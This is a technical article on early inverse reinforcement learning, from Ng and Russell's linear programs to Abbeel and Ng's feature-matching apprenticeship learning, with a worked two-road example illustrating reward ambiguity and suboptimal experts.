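# Early inverse reinforcement learning: from Ng and Russell (2000) to generative adversarial imitation learning (2016)

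## The problem of inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the observed behaviour of a person or program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the behaviour is given, and an observer looks for a reward function that would account for it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with freeway traffic. Recordings of cars on entry ramps contain evidence of the unstated weights a typical driver gives to speed and safety when merging.

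The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in 1998. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) published some of the first methods for solving it. They also found that many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere, account equally well for the same behaviour, a difficulty that has occupied the field ever since.

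### Markov decision processes

Most work on IRL describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function $r$ that assigns a number to each state or state-action pair. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert is the person or program being observed, whether or not it acts well, and a demonstration is one recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions.

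The value of a policy from a starting state is the reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

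A three-state MDP, the two-road example, is enough to show the difficulty. A driver at junction A turns left onto road L or right onto road R, and then stays on that road forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a driver who always turns right spends one step at A and then $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$ discounted steps on R, so the expected discounted visits to (A, L, R) are (1, 0, 9). For a driver who always turns left, they are (1, 9, 0).

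Counts of this kind have a name. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it visits each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The entries always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here. The measure is useful because it separates the driver's behaviour from the reward. The value of a policy is $\sum_{s,a} \rho_{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, and only the second factor involves the reward.

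With three states an observer can treat the reward as a list of three numbers. Real problems have far too many states for that, so most early methods describe each state by a vector of features $\phi(s)$, measured properties such as lane, speed or road type, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The feature expectations of a policy are then

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

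and the value of the policy from the start is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. The observer can estimate $\mu$ for the expert by adding up the discounted features in each demonstration and averaging over demonstrations, with no knowledge of $w$ at all. In the two-road example let the features simply mark which of the three states the driver is in. The feature expectations are then the visit counts, and under weights $w = (w_A, w_L, w_R)$ always turning right is worth $w_A + 9w_R$, while always turning left is worth $w_A + 9w_L$.

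Two experts drive through this junction. The first always turns right. The second turns right in two demonstrations out of three, which gives average visits of (1, 3, 6).

In the forward problem, a designer has all five parts of the MDP and looks for a good policy. In the inverse problem, the observer has every part except the reward and tries to infer it from the expert's policy or a set of demonstrations. This already assumes a lot, because the observer must know how the world responds to every action, see the expert's states and actions without error, and have features that can express what the expert cares about.

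### Why look for the reward

Russell had several uses in mind for IRL. Arora and Doshi report that he expected it to supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. Here the reward itself is the object of interest, as it is for some economists. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers to recover their preferences, and a health economist who studies physicians' treatment decisions to measure how they weigh risk against benefit.

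The other main use is to get a machine to do a task. Writing a reward for driving is difficult even for someone who drives well. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), explain that the designer can list the desiderata but may be unable to specify exactly how to trade them off. Arora and Doshi give an example of an incomplete first attempt, in which a designer gives a car +1 for actions that reduce its speed relative to the merging car and −1 for actions that increase it. This reward captures one aspect of a good merge but leaves out the distances to the cars ahead and behind. The designer has to add a term and a weight for each omission, and find the weights by trial and error.

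Another argument for inferring rewards is that they transfer to new environments. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". According to Arora and Doshi, Russell reasoned that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. If a third road opens at the junction, the rule "turn right" doesn't help a driver judge it, but a driver who has weights for tolls, traffic and surface could rank it at once.

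This is a good argument for having the expert's actual reward, but a much weaker one for using the reward an algorithm infers, which can fit the expert's behaviour perfectly at the old junction and still be wrong about the new one.

### Copying the expert instead

The obvious alternative to inferring a reward is to copy the expert's actions directly. In behavioural cloning, a supervised learning algorithm learns to predict the expert's actions from the states in which the expert took them. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) traces the approach to Dean Pomerleau, who in 1989 recorded coarse camera images and steering angles while driving a vehicle at Carnegie Mellon, and trained a small neural network to map the images to the angles.

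The weakness of cloning is that a driver's mistakes change what the driver sees next. Suppose the copy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations like those in the training data, and has to make $T$ decisions in a row. If each decision stood alone, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\varepsilon$. But the first wrong movement of the wheel takes the car towards the edge of the road, where the human driver almost never went, and the copy has hardly any examples from there. At worst, every later decision is wrong as well. A first mistake at step $t$ then brings $T - t + 1$ mistakes in total, and the expected number is roughly

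$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\, \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

so it grows with the square of $T$. For a hundred decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about five mistakes instead of 0.1.

Bagnell describes this failure in a driving video game. A linear predictor was adequate for the task, and its errors on held-out images were close to its errors on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. The learned driver still failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra training data fixed it.

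DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, fixed the problem of compounding errors. The learner drives, the teacher records the correct steering angle at each moment, and the algorithm retrains on all the data collected so far. With the same number of labelled examples as plain cloning, failures fell to nearly zero per lap, and the theoretical error returned to about $T\varepsilon$. DAgger uses no reward function, so compounding errors are a weaker argument for IRL than they first appear. They show that a learner has to train on the situations its own actions lead to, which DAgger allows as long as a teacher is available to correct those actions.

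Bagnell's stronger reason for wanting a reward is that planners need one. Robots commonly rely on planners that compute actions far ahead, and a planner needs a cost (a negative reward) for every situation it evaluates. Engineers usually set these costs by hand, which is slow. Copying an expert's reactions directly makes no use of the planner and often produces short-sighted behaviour.

### Older forms of the question

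Control engineers had been trying to find the objective behind a given policy since the early 1960s. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and its constraints and recovered the criterion or criteria that lead to it in a few simple cases. Rudolf Kalman usually gets the credit for work from a year later. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues name him as the originator in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, and treat "inverse optimal control" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as synonyms. Bagnell prefers "inverse optimal control", the older name, because reinforcement learning normally means learning in an unknown environment, whereas the inverse problem usually takes the environment as known.

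Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance indices under which a given control law is optimal. He answered this completely for systems with linear dynamics, a linear control law, measurable states, a quadratic loss and a single control variable. In this setting, a stable control law is optimal exactly when its "return difference", a measure of how strongly the feedback acts, has absolute value at least one at every frequency. This means that feedback must reduce the effect of variations in the components. Some stable control laws fail this test, so optimality is a real restriction within Kalman's narrow class.

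Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, pointed out that any control system, even an unstable one, can count as optimal if the loss function can be chosen freely. This is another form of the zero-reward problem, described 35 years before Ng and Russell, whom Arora and Doshi credit with noticing it first. Obermayer and Muckler also had the same motives as Russell. They complained that engineers tried one performance index after another until the behaviour looked right, and they hoped to learn what human operators optimise when they steer a machine by hand. Their calculations, which used published mathematical models of human operators, were inconclusive.

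In economics, the question arose in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studied how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company, decided when each bus needed a new engine. Replacement was expensive, but waiting risked a breakdown. Rust had about ten years of monthly mileage and replacement records, and estimated his model on 104 buses. He wanted to infer the costs that Zurcher was implicitly minimising, including the customer goodwill lost in a breakdown, which did not appear in any ledger. In a footnote, he called this solving the "inverse" problem.

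Rust's method works in two nested loops. The outer loop proposes values for the unknown costs. For each proposal the inner loop solves the forward problem, which gives the value $v$ of keeping and of replacing the engine at every mileage $x$. The model turns these values into a probability of replacement,

$$P(\text{replace} \mid x) = \frac{e^{v(\text{replace},\,x)}}{e^{v(\text{keep},\,x)} + e^{v(\text{replace},\,x)}}$$

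and the outer loop adjusts the costs until Zurcher's actual decisions are as probable as possible. The exponentials come from an assumption that a random shock, visible to Zurcher and hidden from Rust, shifts the value of each option every month. Without the shocks, as Shum, in *Lecture notes*, on the paper, explains, the model implies a fixed cutoff mileage, and it cannot account for two buses with 20,000 miles of which one gets a new engine and the other does not.

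Even in this well-documented case, the decisions gave only weak evidence about some of what Rust wanted to know. He reported that the data clearly reject the hypothesis that Zurcher ignored the future (a discount factor of 0) in favour of a monthly discount factor of 0.9999. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2021) rebuilt the dataset from the raw files and found discrepancies in the original coding. The p-value of Rust's test rose from 0.053 to 0.078, and neither value is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Most IRL methods avoid this problem by assuming the discount factor is known.

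Economists and computer scientists worked on these problems separately for a long time, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that they arrived at closely related mathematics. The choice probabilities that Rust derived from hidden shocks have the same form as those in the later IRL methods that reward an agent for acting randomly.

### Many rewards for one driver

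If the expert who always turns right is acting optimally, then $w_A + 9w_R \ge w_A + 9w_L$, which simplifies to $w_R \ge w_L$. The observer learns only this inequality, however many demonstrations there are. The junction's weight, $w_A$, cancels, so it can take any value.

| Weights on (A, L, R) | Always right | Always left | What the driver would care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | nothing |
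| (0, 0, 1) | 9 | 0 | being on R |
| (0, 0, 100) | 900 | 0 | the same, in smaller units |
| (1, 1, 2) | 19 | 10 | the same, plus 1 everywhere |
| (0, −1, 0) | 0 | −9 | avoiding L |
| (2, 0, 1) | 11 | 2 | the junction most of all, then R |

Turning right is optimal under every reward in the table. The first reward is degenerate because it makes every policy optimal, so it carries no information about this driver. The second, third and fourth differ only in units and zero point, so choosing between them is unnecessary. The last two describe drivers with different concerns.

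These rewards lead to different behaviour if the driver can also wait at the junction for ever, which is worth $10w_A$. Under (0, 0, 1) the driver still turns right, because turning right is worth 9 and waiting is worth 0. Under (0, −1, 0) the two options are equally good. Under (2, 0, 1) the driver waits, because waiting is worth 20 and turning right is worth 11. No amount of observation at the original junction would have distinguished these drivers. Ng and Russell worked out the exact set of rewards that fit a given policy, and later results on potential shaping and identifiability establish which differences within such a set are harmless.

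The same example shows why it is hard to say whether a method has succeeded. Comparing the inferred weights directly with the true ones would penalise a mere change of units. Arora and Doshi favour comparing values, which means finding the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward and measuring how much less it earns than the expert's policy on the true reward. If the true weights are (0, 0, 1) and a method returns (2, 0, 1), this shortfall is zero at the original junction. With waiting allowed it is 9, the largest possible. The measure also requires the true reward, so researchers can use it only in tests where they chose that reward themselves.

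The second expert poses the opposite problem. Visits of (1, 3, 6) are worth $w_A + 3w_L + 6w_R$, which equals the best available value only if $w_L = w_R$. An observer who insists that the expert is optimal must conclude that the driver does not care which road it is, and cannot explain why right turns outnumber left turns two to one. The natural interpretation is that the driver prefers R but sometimes goes left, by mistake or for reasons the observer cannot see. To infer this from the data, the observer must assume something about how experts depart from their best action, as Rust did for the buses.

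## Ng and Russell's linear programs (2000)

According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Boyd and colleagues extended Kalman's 1964 result on optimal control laws to the general linear-quadratic setting in 1994, and Ng and Russell were the first to formulate the inverse problem for MDPs. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proves a theorem that describes exactly which rewards make a policy optimal. It then gives three algorithms that each pick one reward from that set using what Ng and Russell call "natural heuristics".

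### When a policy is optimal

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. With $n$ states, the reward is a list $r$ of $n$ numbers. Row $s$ of the matrix $P_E$ holds the probabilities of each next state when the expert acts in $s$. The matrix $P_a$ holds the corresponding probabilities for an agent that takes action $a$ in every state.

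The value of a state under the expert's policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. For all states at once, with $v$ for the list of values,

$$v = r + \gamma P_E\, v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, and it equals $I + \gamma P_E + \gamma^2 P_E^2 + \dots$ Its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ by an expert who starts in $s$.

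The policy is optimal exactly when the expert could not gain by taking a different action once, in any state, and then going back to the usual policy. Checking single departures is enough. In a longer run of departures, the expert could drop the last one without loss, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. For action $a$ in state $s$, the requirement is

$$r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_E(s,s')\, v(s') \;\ge\; r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\, v(s')$$

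The reward $r(s)$ is the same on both sides and cancels, and so does $\gamma$. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a few lines of lecture slides, what remains is $P_E v \ge P_a v$. Substituting the formula for $v$ gives the theorem:

$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1}\, r \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{in every entry, for every alternative action } a$$

The inverse turns rewards into long-run values, and $P_E - P_a$ is the difference between the two actions' transition probabilities. If the inequality is strict everywhere, the policy is also the only optimal one, as Mittal (2023) notes in a summary of the paper.

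For the driver who always turns right in the two-road example, with states in the order A, L, R and $\gamma = 0.9$, the matrices are

$$P_E = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P_{\text{left}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad (I - 0.9P_E)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&9\\0&10&0\\0&0&10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two transition matrices differ only in the row for A, where the difference is $(0, -1, 1)$. Multiplying this by the inverse gives $(0, -10, 10)$, so the condition is $10r_R - 10r_L \ge 0$, or $r_R \ge r_L$. The comparison of whole policies in the first section gave the same inequality, with 9 in place of 10 because it started at the junction rather than at the first step on the road. The junction's own reward $r_A$ again drops out.

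### The cone of fitting rewards

With $k$ actions, the theorem amounts to $n(k-1)$ linear inequalities in the $n$ unknown rewards. The reward functions that satisfy them form a convex cone, because any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of any two solutions. The zero reward always satisfies the inequalities, so it fits every expert in every MDP.

Choi and Kim point out in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the set also contains every constant reward, which is as uninformative as zero. A driver who receives 5 per step whatever happens has no reason to prefer any action. At the junction, the cone is the half of three-dimensional space where $r_R \ge r_L$, so even watching the observed driver forever rules out only half of all possible rewards.

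Letting the reward depend on the action as well as the state makes the problem worse. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, prove the theorem for this case, where the inequality includes the difference in immediate reward between the expert's action and the alternative. A reward of 1 for doing whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else satisfies this condition strictly in every state, for any expert. It isn't constant, and it makes the expert's policy the unique optimum. But it only restates the policy as a reward, and it would be useless at a junction with a third road. Ng and Russell's formulation excludes this reward because it lets rewards depend only on the state.

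### A linear program for a known policy

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves large ones quickly. The theorem already supplies the inequalities, so an observer could run such a program without an objective, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). The program could then return a reward of zero for every state.

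Ng and Russell's objective has two parts. Write $g_a(s)$ for the entry of the theorem's left-hand side that belongs to state $s$ and alternative $a$, in other words the gap between the expert's action and $a$. Their program is

$$\max_r \;\; \sum_s \min_{a}\, g_a(s) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |r(s)| \qquad \text{subject to} \quad g_a(s) \ge 0, \quad |r(s)| \le r_{\max}$$

where the minimum runs over the actions that the expert doesn't take. The first sum adds up, over states, the gap between the expert's action and the second-best one. The second is the L1 norm of the reward, the sum of its absolute values, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. As The Gradient explains, this penalty encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. The bound $r_{\max}$ is necessary because the gaps could otherwise grow without limit.

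Minimums and absolute values are not linear, but a standard reformulation replaces them with extra variables and linear constraints. For each state $s$, it adds a variable $t_s$ that is no greater than any of the gaps there, and a variable $u_s$ that is no less than $r(s)$ or $-r(s)$. The program then maximises $\sum t_s - \lambda \sum u_s$, which raises $t_s$ to the smallest gap and lowers $u_s$ to $|r(s)|$.

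On roads L and R both actions have the same effect, so in the two-road example only the junction contributes a gap. The objective is

$$10(r_R - r_L) - \lambda\left(|r_A| + |r_L| + |r_R|\right)$$

Let $r_{\max} = 1$. Raising $r_R$ from 0 to 1 adds 10 to the objective and subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$, and lowering $r_L$ from 0 to −1 has the same effect. Moving $r_A$ away from 0 adds only a penalty. The program therefore returns $(0, -1, 1)$ for any positive $\lambda$ below 10, and zero everywhere for any $\lambda$ above 10. Without the penalty, $r_A$ can take any value between −1 and 1.

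The sudden jump to zero can occur in other problems too. Doubling a reward doubles both the gaps and the penalty, so scaling up a reward with a positive score keeps raising the score until one of the reward's entries reaches the bound. Ties aside, the program therefore returns either zero or a reward with at least one entry at the maximum size. The observer chose that maximum, so we can't infer from the size of the answer how much the driver cares.

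The original objective may fail when there are several optimal policies, because it counts only the gap to the second-best action, which may be just as good as the best. Choi and Kim had more success with the sum of the gaps to all the alternatives. Suppose the driver can enter road R from either of two lanes, and the model lists these as separate actions. The second-best action is now the other lane, so the gap is zero whatever the reward, and the program returns a reward of zero for every positive $\lambda$. With the sum, the gap to the left turn counts too, and the answer is $(0, -1, 1)$ as before, as long as $\lambda$ is below 10.

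An alternative is to fix the gap in advance. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2019, does this with an L1-regularised support vector machine, which looks for small weights that achieve a required margin. It aims to return a reward that actually generates the given policy. A required gap of 1 at the junction means that $r_R - r_L$ must be at least 0.1, which rules out the all-zero reward. The solution is still not unique, because $(0, 0, 0.1)$ and $(0, -0.1, 0)$ both reach the required gap with the same L1 norm.

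### Large and continuous state spaces

When a state consists of a position and a speed, there are infinitely many states and no finite matrix to invert. For such problems Ng and Russell used feature-based rewards, $w \cdot \phi(s)$, with each weight between −1 and 1. The value function is then a weighted sum too. If $v_i$ is the value that the expert's policy would have with feature $i$ as the entire reward, then

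$$v = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

The observer estimates each $v_i$ once, and the program has to find $d$ weights instead of one reward per state.

Optimality still imposes an inequality in every state, so the program checks only a large finite sample of them. A more awkward problem is that the features may be too crude. It can happen that no weighted sum of them, apart from a degenerate one, makes the expert exactly optimal. Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations and charged double for them. A gap of $x$ between the expert's action and the second-best one contributes

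$$p(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ 2x & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

to the objective. Since $p(x)$ is the smaller of $x$ and $2x$, the problem is still a linear program.

Choi and Kim note that Ng and Russell chose the factor of 2 heuristically. With this factor, a violation of 1 in one sampled state still raises the program's objective if it allows the gaps in other sampled states to grow by more than 2 in total. The reward the program returns may therefore fail to make the expert optimal, even in the sampled states, and sampling more states would not remove that possibility.

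### Learning from recorded trajectories

Observers rarely know what the expert would do in every state. A driver's recordings, for example, cover only the situations that came up. Ng and Russell's last algorithm uses a finite set of demonstrations from a starting state $s_0$ instead of the full policy. The observer must still know the transition probabilities, as Choi and Kim point out, or at least have a simulator.

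The algorithm alternates between proposing weights and finding policies that do well under them:

1. Estimate the expert's value as a function of the weights, by averaging the discounted features over the demonstrations.
2. Start a list of rival policies with one random policy, and estimate its value in the same way from simulated runs.
3. Solve a linear program for the weights that maximise $\sum_i p\big(V_E(s_0) - V_i(s_0)\big)$, where $V_E$ is the expert's value, $V_i$ is the value of the $i$-th rival, and each weight lies between −1 and 1.
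4. Find the optimal policy for these weights, add it to the list, and return to step 3 until the reward is satisfactory.

The method compares whole policies instead of comparing actions state by state. Each new rival to the expert is the policy that earns the most under the current guess at the reward. If it earns much more than the expert under that guess, the guess is probably wrong, and the next linear program has to include that rival in the comparison.

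At the two-road junction, a random policy that turns each way half the time has average visits of (1, 4.5, 4.5). The expert's visits are (1, 0, 9), so the expert's advantage is $4.5(w_R - w_L)$. The program sets $w_L = -1$ and $w_R = 1$. The best policy under these weights always turns right, as the expert does, so the search ends after one round. This version has no L1 penalty, so it does not determine $w_A$. If the solver returns $w_A = 1$, waiting at the junction forever is worth 10, the same as turning right.

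Step 4 takes the most computation because it requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng kept the same alternation but aimed to match the expert's feature expectations instead of identifying the reward.

### Three small experiments

Ng and Russell demonstrated the algorithms on simple discrete and continuous problems with rewards they had chosen themselves. Shaz-5's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* describes all three designs and reports on a re-implementation of them.

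In the discrete problem, an agent starts in the lower-left square of a 5×5 grid and heads for the upper-right square, where it stays. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only one square carries a reward. Shaz-5 obtained a reward close to the true one from a trained agent's policy. In Ng and Russell's own results, which The Gradient reproduces, the estimated reward became simpler as $\lambda$ increased.

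The grid has 25 unknown rewards and 75 inequalities. On the four diagonal squares before the goal, going up and going right are mirror images of each other, so they are equally good under the true reward and the gap between the best and second-best actions is zero. A reward that strictly favours whichever move the expert made on those squares has a larger gap there than the true reward does. The grid is also an easy test for the sparsity heuristic, because the true reward is on a single square and an L1 penalty tends to produce rewards like that.

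The second problem was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the goal, without discounting. The algorithm had to build a reward from 26 Gaussian bumps spread over the car's position. According to Shaz-5, the result captured the structure of the true reward. But the choice of features made this easier, because they left out velocity, which doesn't affect the true reward.

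This task is also an exception to the rule that adding a constant to a reward does not change the best policy, because rewards stop when the car reaches the goal. If every step before that earned +1 instead of −1, the best policy would be to stay in the valley.

For the trajectory algorithm, Ng and Russell used a continuous version of the grid. The agent moves around a unit square in noisy steps of 0.2. It earns 1 in the corner where both coordinates are above 0.8, which is 4 per cent of the area, and 0 elsewhere. This time the agent does not stop when it reaches that corner. With two-dimensional Gaussian features, the algorithm produced what Shaz-5 calls "reasonable solutions".

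These experiments show that the programs run and can return sensible rewards when the model is accurate and the expert is optimal. They give little evidence about which reward a program would return if the true reward were spread thinly over many states, or if the expert had only a slight preference.

### Why the heuristics are not evidence

A driver whose true reward is $(0, 0.9, 1)$ barely prefers R to L but still turns right every time. In the units of the theorem, the true gap is 1. The known-policy program returns $(0, -1, 1)$, with a gap of 20, and it would return the same for a driver who hates road L. If a toll takes 0.5 off the reward for each step on R, the real driver switches to L, which gives 0.9 per step against 0.5 on R. Under the inferred reward, the driver keeps turning right.

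So the observer cannot infer a strong preference from the large gap, because the gap is large only because the observer looked for a reward that made it so. A large gap has a practical argument in its favor, since a planner with slightly wrong transition probabilities is more likely to reproduce the expert's choices if the reward makes them much better than the alternatives. That is a good reason to give a robot such a reward, but not to believe that the expert has it.

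The case for sparsity is a little better. According to the slides from Brown University, a reward function may be sparser than the corresponding utility function. In the 5×5 grid, only one square carries the reward, but every square has a positive value because the agent can reach the goal from it. A short list of rewarded states is also easier for a person to check. If people's goals tend to be sparse, the penalty encodes a reasonable guess about them, though the observer makes that guess before seeing any behaviour.

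That guess also depends on how the observer draws the map. Split road R into two states, R1 and R2, which the driver visits alternately, starting with R1. Nothing about the road or the driver has changed. The discounted visits that used to belong to a single state now divide into about 5.26 and 4.74, and the junction's gap becomes

$$5.26\,r_{R1} + 4.74\,r_{R2} - 10\,r_L$$

With $\lambda = 6$, putting a positive reward on R1 or R2 now lowers the objective, while putting a negative reward on L still raises it. The program therefore returns −1 for L and zero for everything else. On the original map, with the same $\lambda$, it returned $(0, -1, 1)$. The inferred driver still dislikes L but no longer likes R, and would be just as happy to wait at the junction.

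Choi and Kim describe the selection rules in IRL algorithms as "preferences on reward functions". The word "preferences" fits Ng and Russell's heuristics. The theorem identifies which rewards are compatible with the behaviour, and the heuristics select among them using criteria that no further observation of the same expert could confirm or refute.

### Experts who are not optimal

The theorem assumes an optimal expert, and small departures from optimality can greatly change the recovered reward. The second driver in the two-road example, who turns right two times out of three, fits only rewards with $r_L = r_R$. These all have a gap of zero, so the known-policy program returns a reward of zero everywhere for any positive $\lambda$. If an observer instead enters the driver's more frequent choice as the policy, the program returns $(0, -1, 1)$, the same reward as for a driver who has never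 turned left.

The trajectory algorithm tolerates violations, but it doesn't do much better. The second driver's average visits are (1, 3, 6), so against the random policy the driver has an advantage of $1.5(w_R - w_L)$. The first round again returns $w_L = -1$ and $w_R = 1$. Under these weights, leaving out the junction, the driver earns 3 and the policy of always turning right earns 9. Always turning right joins the list of rivals, and the second round compares three kinds of answer:

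| $(w_L, w_R)$ | Against the random policy | Against always right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), prefers R | 3 | −6, doubled to −12 | −9 |
| (0, 0), no preference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1), prefers L | −3, doubled to −6 | 6 | 0 |

A preference for R, which is correct, now has the worst score. A preference for L, which the driver takes half as often, scores the same as having no preference. If the software breaks the tie in favour of L, the next rival policy is always turning left, and the software returns to a preference for R in the round after that.

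Choi and Kim prove that this method finds the most probable reward under a particular model of mistakes. In that model, all rewards are equally likely in advance, and the probability of the demonstrations falls exponentially with the expert's shortfall, the difference between the best achievable value and the expert's. For the second driver, the shortfall is $3(w_R - w_L)$ if R is the better road and $6(w_L - w_R)$ if L is. A preference for R therefore produces half the shortfall of an equally strong preference for L, which partly reflects the driver's right turns. But the shortfall is smallest when the driver has no preference, and the zero reward always gives a shortfall of zero.

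According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell named suboptimal actions as an important problem for later research. Mittal lists other questions they left open, including how to deal with noisy measurements of the expert's actions, what potential shaping implies for the choice of reward, when the reward is identifiable, and how to handle experts who cannot see the full state. In 2011, Choi and Kim addressed the last question by extending the linear program to experts who act on beliefs about a hidden state, though they still assumed that the expert acts optimally on those beliefs.

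## Apprenticeship learning by matching features (2004)

Ng and Russell's algorithms choose one of the many rewards that fit an expert's behavior, and no amount of watching the same expert can show whether the choice was right. Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by looking for a policy that performs about as well as the expert on the expert's true reward, without requiring the algorithm to identify that reward.

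As in Ng and Russell's work on large state spaces, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. The learner knows the transition probabilities or has a simulator, and can find an optimal policy for any weights. The expert may be trying to maximise the reward without quite succeeding.

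In 1997, Atkeson and Schaal taught a robot arm using a reward that penalised any departure from the demonstrated path. Abbeel and Ng point out that this cannot work for highway driving, where the traffic is different each time. They therefore had the learner match the driver's feature expectations instead of the exact path.

### Why close features mean close values

Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner has found a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of them. Since the value of a policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, the two values under any allowed weights differ by

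$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; 1 \cdot \varepsilon$$

The first step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The second holds because the length of $w$ is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The true weights $w^*$ are among the allowed weights, so the value of the learner's policy under the true reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's.

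Degenerate rewards are not a problem here. The zero reward still fits the expert's behavior, but the learner doesn't have to rule it out because the inequality holds for every candidate reward.

Matching is also the only way to get such a guarantee. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as both necessary and sufficient for equal performance. If the two vectors of feature expectations differ by some non-zero $d$, weights proportional to $d$ give the two policies different values, and those might be the expert's true weights.

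### The max-margin algorithm

It remains to find a policy that matches. The first of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms keeps the alternation between guessing weights and planning from Ng and Russell's trajectory method:

1. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin $t$. In symbols, maximise $t$ subject to $w \cdot \mu_E \ge w \cdot \mu_j + t$ for every earlier policy $j$.
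3. If $t \le \varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise find the optimal policy for these weights.
5. Compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Ng and Russell added up the expert's advantages over all the rivals, doubling the negative ones. Here only the smallest advantage counts. The weights are also limited by a bound on the length of the whole vector instead of a separate bound on each weight, so step 2 is a quadratic program rather than a linear one.

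Step 2 is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of labelled points by the widest possible gap. One group contains only the expert's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the learner's policies. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post comparing the method with a later proposal, describes the so-called reward as a classifier that separates the expert from the learner's attempts so far, and step 4 as a search for a policy that the classifier would misclassify as the expert.

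When the algorithm stops, no weights of length 1 or less give the expert an advantage of more than $\varepsilon$ over every policy on the list. Some policy on the list is therefore nearly as good as the expert under the true weights, but we can't tell which one without knowing those weights.

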